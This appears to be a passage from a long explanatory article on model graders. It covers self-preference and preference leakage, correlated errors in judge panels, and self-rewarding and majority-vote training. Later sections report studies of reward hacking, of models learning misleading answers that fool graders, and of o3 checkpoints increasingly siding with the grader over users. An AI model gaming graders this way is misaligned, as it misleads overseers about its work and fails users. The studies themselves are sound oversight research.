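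A strong model's failures may also be harder to catch, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how accurately all twelve graders had judged them. In the two hardest groups, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14. The ratio for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may account for much of that model's apparent bias.

The bias was smaller on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with written criteria, but large enough to affect rankings. After an adjustment for general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. Meta's two Llama 4 models were stricter with their own answers than with others'. On criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was 1.46 times as likely to pass its own answer as Claude's. This comparison resembles the replacement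 test, since both answers had failed the same criterion. But the gold labels were majority votes of five models, and those models may share mistakes.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers of about equal quality. Two other models scored 2,000 answers from 20 models on a 10-point scale, and answers within a quarter of a point of each other counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs that other models had written.

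Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its ability to spot clearly better ones predicted whether it would be neutral.

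The baseline corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. It counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the grader's verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped. Subtracting it corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but not for the grader's other preferences. A grader that prefers bulleted lists and uses them in its own answers would still appear to favor itself. The quality scores also come from models. In a check on cases chosen to be close, they matched human experts' groupings of equally good answers 80% of the time.

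Three models appear in both studies, and the results for each depend on the task:

| Grader | LiveCodeBench (1 = neutral) | HealthBench (1 = neutral) | Equal-quality answers (0 = neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 | −23 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.10 | +15 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 1.03 | +18 points |

A developer therefore cannot use a single figure to correct for a grader's self-preference in every setting. Extra reasoning does not reliably remove the bias either. Chen and colleagues found that graders chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues, using the replacement test, found that step-by-step reasoning helped inconsistently and seemed to increase the bias in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction in the bias when they gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more reasoning effort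 on a test of following instructions.

### Recognition, familiar wording and length

Pombal and colleagues also tested three possible explanations for self-preference. One is that graders favor familiar wording. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text, as it usually can with its own writing. If familiarity fully explained the bias, the bias would vanish among texts with similarly low perplexity. Among the most predictable quarter of texts, the ratio for nine openly available models was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. It was 1.03 on HealthBench, where most of these models had shown little self-preference anyway.

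Self-preference also grew with output length on both benchmarks. Longer outputs are harder to check, so the cause may again be uncertainty rather than a preference for length.

The ratio differed most clearly by whether graders recognized their own outputs. On LiveCodeBench, it was 1.88 when they did and 0.72 when they did not. This supports the idea from 2024, but it is a correlation. A model may recognize its own text by the same features of style that lead it to grade the text leniently, in which case recognition does not cause the leniency.

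*Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of open-ended tasks, examines two more factors, the style of the answers and the data developers use in the later stages of training. Both matter for a bias that extends beyond a grader's own answers.

### Preference leakage

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a stronger model. If the stronger model or a closely related one then grades the student, it may favor the student's answers because they resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three stronger models then graded the students against one another.

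Their leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its win rate under another student's teacher. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o grades them, but in only 40% when Gemini does. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth above it, which gives a score of 20%. Li and colleagues calculate this for both students and take the mean. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, built on the small model Mistral 7B, the score depended on how closely the grader was related to the model that wrote the training data:

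| Relation of the grader to the writer of the training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the grader's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The graders did about as well as guessing, or worse, when asked whether an answer came from their own student. Yet a simple classifier could tell from 82% of answers which of the three teachers had trained the student, so the students had picked up distinctive features. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic features, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Changing the format had nearly the same effect, so a grader can evidently favor familiar features without recognizing that they come from its own student.

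A common precaution is to use a grader from another company, but this may not remove the bias. In the second row of the table, the training data came from a Mistral model, and the graders were GPT-4o and Gemini. But the Mistral model had been trained on the graders' answers, and it passed their preferences on to the next student almost in full. Developers seldom disclose all their training data, so outsiders may be unable to trace such a connection. The score also rose steadily with the share of a teacher's answers in the training data, and no share was small enough to be safe.

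A grader from another company may share the same bias. The leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, at −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with the other. Because the score measures only how far two graders differ, it would be near zero if neither was biased or if both overrated the same student. In the second case, replacing one grader with the other would not correct the bias.

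Human labels can expose a bias that two graders share. Li and colleagues collected human verdicts on pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4's grading errors in favor of that model exceeded its errors against it by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but telling it to avoid the bias did not help.

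### Models that screen résumés

Employers now use language models to screen applicants, many of whom use the same models to write their résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were in wide use. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its text. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the one it judged stronger.

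After Xu and colleagues controlled for length, tone and other measurable features of the writing, the five larger models still showed a bias of 67% to 82%. This figure is how often a model chose its own summary minus how often it chose the human one, so GPT-4o, at 82%, chose its own about 91% of the time. The three graders that the researchers checked against human readers also chose their own summaries in cases where the readers preferred the human version.

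They then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, a grader received two résumés from each of five candidates, one human-written and one with the grader's own summary, and shortlisted four of the ten. Depending on the occupation, the versions with the grader's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. In the paired comparisons, telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%.

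Xu and colleagues conclude that applicants gain by using the same model as the employer. Their simulation cannot show this because it included no summaries from other models, which might have helped applicants just as much. When they compared models directly, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. With human verdicts as the standard, none of the three graders significantly favored its own summaries over another model's. The results are better evidence of a preference for AI-written text than of self-preference. Either preference would put an applicant who wrote without AI at a disadvantage, even though both versions of each résumé described the same person.

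## What a panel of nine model graders adds

Since each model grader has its own biases, a company could have several models grade the same answer and take a majority vote. This works well if the models make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine and found that it carried about as much information as two independent votes.

### Why more voters should help

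The mathematical argument for panels is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It applies when voters choose independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these conditions, the more voters there are, the more likely the majority is to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

A majority vote quickly becomes more accurate as independent graders are added. If each grader is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78%. Five graders reach 84%, nine reach 90% and twenty-five reach 98%.

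Graders who never communicate are not necessarily independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that such voters can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts and methods. For example, nine graders of the kettle conversation would all miss the expired card. When shared evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and a larger panel makes a wrong majority more likely.

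*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter et al., 2024) proposed replacing one large grader with several small ones from different companies. Its panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. The panel also agreed more closely with people about whether answers to factual questions were correct, with kappas of 0.76 to 0.91 on three datasets, compared with 0.63 to 0.84 for GPT-4. Part of this lead came from GPT-4's instructions, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.63 to 0.73 on the dataset where it did worst.

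The panel was hardly better than its best member. It led by 0.014 and 0.004 on two datasets and trailed by 0.006 on the third. But the best member was Haiku on two datasets and Command R on the other, so users of the panel didn't need to know which model to choose.

### The experiment

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model labeled 1,000 items from each of three datasets that test natural language inference, or working out what follows from a text.

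In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a grader decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One SNLI item pairs a description of a woman wearing headphones on a bench with the claim that she is listening to music. Of 100 people, 93 answered "neither", presumably because headphones can be silent. In the third dataset, AlphaNLI, the grader picks the more likely of two explanations for how one situation led to another.

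Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected the human labels, 100 for each item, in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Kohli used each item's most common label as the gold label.

### From nine votes to two

Kohli calculated the correlation (φ) between the errors of every pair of graders. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both graders fail on exactly the same items. The average on MNLI was 0.391. Two graders that each get 300 of 1,000 items wrong would both be wrong on about 90 items if their errors were unrelated, but on about 172 with a φ of 0.391.

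A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Averaging the independent errors of *k* graders divides their variance by *k*, as with repeated runs of one grader. If every pair of errors has correlation φ, the variance of the average is 1 + (*k* − 1)φ times as large. The effective number of votes is the number of independent graders whose average would have the same variance. For the panel of nine, with φ = 0.391, it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2.

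Adding more graders of the same kind cannot raise this number above 1/φ, which is about 2.6, because averaging cancels only the errors that graders don't share. At this level of correlation, five graders are worth 1.95 votes and a hundred are worth 2.52. Nine graders whose errors were less similar (an average φ of 0.20) would be worth about 3.5 votes.

The panel was worth 2.35 independent votes on SNLI and 2.48 on AlphaNLI. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature barely changed the MNLI figure. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, because their errors became more alike.

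Newer models have not changed this. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same three datasets with 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. By Kohli's measure, the 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. The number depends on what the votes are for. Li and colleagues also compared how the models' votes and the 100 human labels were split among the options, and the panel matched the human split about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would.

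### The panel against its best member

The panel beat its best member on only one dataset, by 0.2 points. Kohli also tested it on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench:

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single grader | Predicted for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

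The last column comes from a simulation. It drew each grader's vote on each item separately, using that grader's error rates on items with the same gold label and a similar amount of human disagreement.

The best grader was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, but a company without gold labels would not know this. The nine graders averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly picked grader would be on average. This benefit is real but much smaller than the theorem predicts.

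Some members made the panel worse. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's MNLI accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other models also helped. Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Claude's, the highest of any pair, so its vote often repeated another member's mistake. Choosing models from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. The average correlation was 0.39 between companies and about 0.44 within them, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies.

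### When all nine agree

All nine graders gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 290 of these, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of the unanimous labels would have been wrong, but 9.1% were. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but did not all choose the same wrong label. In total, no grader was right on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On about half of the 51, most of the graders labeled the item a contradiction and most people did not.

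The extra votes added little beyond what two independent graders would provide. If two such graders were each right 67.5% of the time, with their errors split evenly between the two wrong labels, both would be right on 45.6% of items and they would agree on a wrong label on 5.3%. When they agreed, they would therefore be right about 90% of the time, almost exactly as often as the panel was when it was unanimous.

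### Why cleverer vote counting barely helped

A majority vote counts every grader equally. Kohli also tried weighting each grader by its accuracy, which raised the panel's score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The graders' accuracy ranged only from 64% to 72%, so the weights were nearly equal and rarely changed the result.

The Dawid–Skene method estimates each grader's reliability without gold labels, using how often the grader agrees with the others. It assumes that the graders' errors are independent given the correct label, so when several graders share a mistake, it treats their agreement as evidence of reliability. The method lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. The AlphaNLI gain was the best result from either method, and it closed about 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent votes.

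A third method gave less weight to graders with similar errors. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation, but the tests don't support so broad a conclusion. At least one grader was right on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so a method that always picked a correct grader when there was one could reach 94.9%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes the general point that the share of items on which every model fails limits any way of combining them, and that correlations between pairs of models cannot reveal this share. The share was 5.2% on a set of math problems and zero on 130 graduate-level science questions answered by 52 models, though with four options per question, some models would be right by luck. The difficulty is identifying which model is right on each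 question.

Choosing the panel's members carefully helps a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models, then replaced up to two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower. The swaps that added the most variety made the panels' errors much less alike and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains might be smaller on new items.

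### Are the items to blame?

Many of the items have no clear right answer. For MNLI and SNLI, Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. When they collected 100 new labels per item, the most common label changed for 32% of the MNLI items and 25% of the SNLI items. On one item, raters split 50 to 50 over whether a person gliding with a huge parachute implies that the person is "falling to safety".

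Some of the panel's errors are defensible minority opinions. Of the 51 items that all nine graders got wrong, 36 were among the third of items that people disagreed on most. On average, 35% of people chose the panel's answer on these 51 items.

But the graders' errors were also similar where people agreed. On the 179 MNLI items for which at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was worth 2.67 votes. It was worth only 2.48 votes on the AlphaNLI items, which Nie and colleagues had not selected for disagreement, and only 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

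Kohli also found that ten human labels drawn at random for each item were worth fewer than ten votes: 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Each label was drawn separately, so these simulated raters could make the same mistakes only because some items were harder than others. The formula counts this shared difficulty as lost independence.

It is therefore unfair to expect the nine models to be worth nine votes. By the same formula, nine such human raters would be worth 5.5 votes on MNLI, 4.6 on SNLI and 3.9 on AlphaNLI. The nine models reached 40%, 51% and 64% of those figures, respectively. The gap between the models and the human raters is the more worrying part of the shortfall, because the difficulty that people experienced does not explain it.

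### Shared wrong answers and higher grades

Models also often choose the same wrong answers on ordinary exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

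Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Weaker models scored too high because they got credit for making the same mistakes as the grader, while stronger models lost credit when they were right and the grader was wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, where graders assessed written answers without an answer key. They first measured how much two models' multiple-choice answers agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Nine graders then marked other models' written answers to the same questions as right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama 51%.

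All nine graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being graded, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65. The problem of self-preference therefore extends to similar models that a grader has no connection with. The study does not show that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a grader without also changing its abilities.

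### Agreement as confirmation

How much a second model's agreement is worth depends on how often both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement and calculate it as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

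This is why a second model from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

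They also describe a check that needs no gold labels. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they have made a shared error, because the claims can't both be true. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so the number of shared errors it finds is a minimum.

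A model's agreement with itself can mislead in the same way, which matters because some developers reward a model in training for giving its most common answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed questions that models had answered 50 times each. On 77% of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

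Agreement is still useful for deciding which items people should check. Kohli's panel made 280 errors on MNLI, and 251 of them were on the 681 items where the graders disagreed. A company that had people check only those items would skip the 319 unanimous verdicts and miss 29 errors. To estimate how many errors it was missing, it would also have to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

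## Training a model on its own verdicts

In the kettle example, the grader cannot tell whether a refund the chatbot claims to have made is real. This error makes some grades too high, and if the shop trains the chatbot on them, it also changes how the chatbot behaves. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same message, each reply gets a reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. The reward can come from a test, users' ratings or a model grader. This grader would give a higher reward to a reply that claims a refund than to one that admits a delay, so the chatbot would learn to claim refunds that the shop never sent.

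Grading errors have this effect only when they consistently favor one kind of reply. A grader that adds half a point to every reply does no harm, because training compares replies with one another. Random errors mostly cancel out over many examples. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats a grader's bias as varying with the reply. Reward hacking occurs when training increases this bias while true quality stays the same or falls.

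### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model write answers, grade them and learn from the grades. They started with Meta's Llama 2 70B and proceeded as follows:

1. Train the model on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. This produces the first model.
2. Collect new instructions, which a separate model writes.
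3. Have the first model write four answers to each instruction and grade each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.
4. Pair the answer that has the highest average grade with the one that has the lowest, and drop ties.
5. Train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one. This produces the second model.
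6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the second model as both writer and grader, which produces the third.

| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science exam questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
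| Factual questions (NQ) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled, and the model became a slightly better grader without any new grading examples. But GPT-4 judged the wins, and another model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each round of training. Scores mostly fell on tests with an answer key. Yuan and colleagues consider these scores roughly stable and point out that the training instructions were mostly unrelated to the skills tested.

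The average answer also became 2.3 times as long, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have helped the later models win. They compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written each one, and also preferred the later models. This supports GPT-4's verdict, but the sample was small and the raters were the researchers. The model probably learned to write answers that readers like better, but there is little sign that it learned more facts or math.

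Later work tried to fix two weaknesses of the method. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a grader that stops improving limits what the model can learn and leads to reward hacking, so a successor called Meta-Rewarding also has the model grade its own grading. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that the earlier methods did poorly in mathematics. Its method has the model grade each step of a solution separately.

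### Rewarding the most common answer

In mathematics, a model can produce rewards without grading anything. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated its most common final answer as correct. Answers that matched it received a reward of 1, and all others received 0. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, since the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the correct answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions.

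At the start of training on the AIME problems, the most common answer was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose a model answers 17 times 23 ten times. It gives 381 three times, the correct 391 once and six other numbers once each. The most common answer, 381, becomes the label, so the three answers of 381 wrongly get a reward of 1 and the 391 wrongly gets 0. The other six answers correctly get 0, so 60% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

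The 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards are. When the vote is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong too, so training on that question favors a wrong answer.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) used the same kind of reward for longer training runs and tested the model on separate competition problems. With two of the three training sets, the model's peak accuracy matched that of training on correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy at first rose just as quickly. It peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at roughly 75% of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed while the reward jumped.

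### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions many times each. On 70 of them, its most common answer is right and makes up 60% of its attempts. On the other 30, it gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its attempts and the right answer in 40%. Its accuracy on a single attempt is therefore 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%, or 54%.

Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the leading answer. If that answer starts with a 60% share, its odds are 1.5 to 1. They rise to 3 to 1 (75%) after one round, 6 to 1 (86%) after two, and 12 to 1 (92%) after three.

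| Round | Share of attempts that match the leading answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 54% |
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 67% |
| Limit | 100% | 70% |

The share in the middle column is also the average reward. It overstates accuracy by 6 points at first and by 30 at the end. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, under this reward, the probability of the model's leading answer to a question approaches 1 whether or not the answer is right.

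The majority vote stays 70% accurate throughout training. Training only teaches the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have chosen by voting. It also removes nearly all the disagreement that people could have used to decide which answers to check.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

The example treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest comes from the other questions in the same training step. A wrong label therefore matters mainly when it pushes the model in the same direction as many other wrong labels.

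To test this, they compared how training on flawed rewards would change a model with how training on correct rewards would change it. A score of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they point in opposing directions. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Direction score |
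|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, some reversed by a rule about length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, more reversed by the same rule | 31% | −0.13 |

Random errors canceled out even when a fifth of the rewards were wrong, but the same number of errors with a common pattern ruined the training signal. A reward model, a model trained to score answers, came out at 0.98, slightly but measurably below 1. Like a panel's correlated errors, its preferences don't cancel out, because they apply to every question.

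What a model learns from correct votes on some questions can fix its answers to others, which helps explain why some models end up better than their own starting majority vote, as happened in TTRL. Wilson and colleagues tested a model on 134 hard problems that it had not trained on. Before training, the majority vote was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance would produce.

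Even so, most of the gain resembled the invented example. On a set of 500 problems, single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from training on correct answers. Majority-vote accuracy rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 with correct answers. Wilson and colleagues followed training for only 20 steps, whereas the collapse on DAPO came after hundreds.

### One answer for every question

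A model can get the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. If the model in the worked example answered "0" to all 100 questions, its attempts would always agree and its reward would rise from 92% to 100%. Its accuracy would fall to the share of questions whose answer is 0.

This is close to what happened on DAPO. After the collapse, Shafayat and colleagues found that the model wrote nearly random text and then gave the same final answer to almost every question. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes reasoned correctly but still gave "0" as its answer.

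Training on more questions can make this worse. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the pull toward each question's own leading answer weakens as questions are added, while a tendency shared by all questions strengthens at the same rate regardless of their number. With enough questions, the shared tendency can outweigh the pull toward individual answers. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in accuracy when they trained on only 30 competition problems, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that small datasets prevent collapse.

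The choice of model also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialized in mathematics remained stable during long training on majority votes, and only on math problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal framework for when such labels are reliable. A developer can't yet calculate in advance how long a run will keep improving.

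### Measuring over-optimization

Over-optimization is the stage of training when true quality falls as the reward rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) with two kinds of reward model. A 6-billion-parameter model served as the "gold" standard and labeled pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized answers for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

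They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favorite. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. These formulas fit the gold score *R*:

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the optimized answers have moved from what the original model would write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how strongly further optimization reduces them. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data.

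Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score for best-of-*n* then peaks at 1 when *d* = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, raises *d* to about 3.2 and lowers the gold score to 0.66, because a larger pool is more likely to include an answer that the proxy overrates.

Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers by the proxy would raise the true score less than the proxy score, but the true score would never fall. The decline must therefore have come from errors of another kind, such as proxies giving higher scores for features that the gold model did not reward. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak true score.

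The gold standard was a model, so the experiment shows how one model's score can diverge from another's, not from human opinion or an outcome. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO, the training method in the self-rewarding study, but its "gold" scores also came from a model, GPT-4.

### Training against today's graders

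Researchers now run similar tests with language models that grade against rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family both score answers from the model being trained every 20 training steps. If one grader is always stricter by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant. A widening gap, with the training grader's scores rising and the stronger grader's falling, is a sign of reward hacking.

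In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the original grader gave answers from models trained with a rubric an average score of 0.83 out of 1, but a more careful regrading by a model gave them 0.42. At one stage of training, all eight answers got full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished better answers from worse ones on those prompts.

Other studies report related failures. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarizes research in which models learned to meet a rubric's literal criteria while their answers got worse overall. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that graders without special training are easy to exploit when they supply the reward, even on school math problems. Model graders have also given high marks to answers with no content. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a meaningless change raised a system's score.

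A second grader may miss reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with reasoning graders did well partly by learning to produce misleading answers, which also scored highly with a separate gold-standard grader and on the Arena-Hard benchmark. A rising score from a stronger grader therefore does not rule out reward hacking, though a falling score is good evidence of it.

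Better grading procedures help when the grader can solve the task. A grader that only looks at a finished solution may reward it for being plausible. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), making the grader commit to its own answer first reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. This doesn't help with questions that the grader would also get wrong.

### Models that side with the grader

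A model may also learn a more general lesson from training, which is to work out what the grader wants and provide it. This lesson is hard to detect because such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to distinguish such a model from one that behaves well for other reasons.

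The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during a training run that did not include safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies wrote code in the style that the grader preferred in their own documents, then the grader's supposed preferences were influencing them more than the users' were.

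Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the alternative was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The increase was clear on two of the four main task sets, and results were mixed on the other two. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the results changed much less during training.

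Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then faced a coding task that required it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

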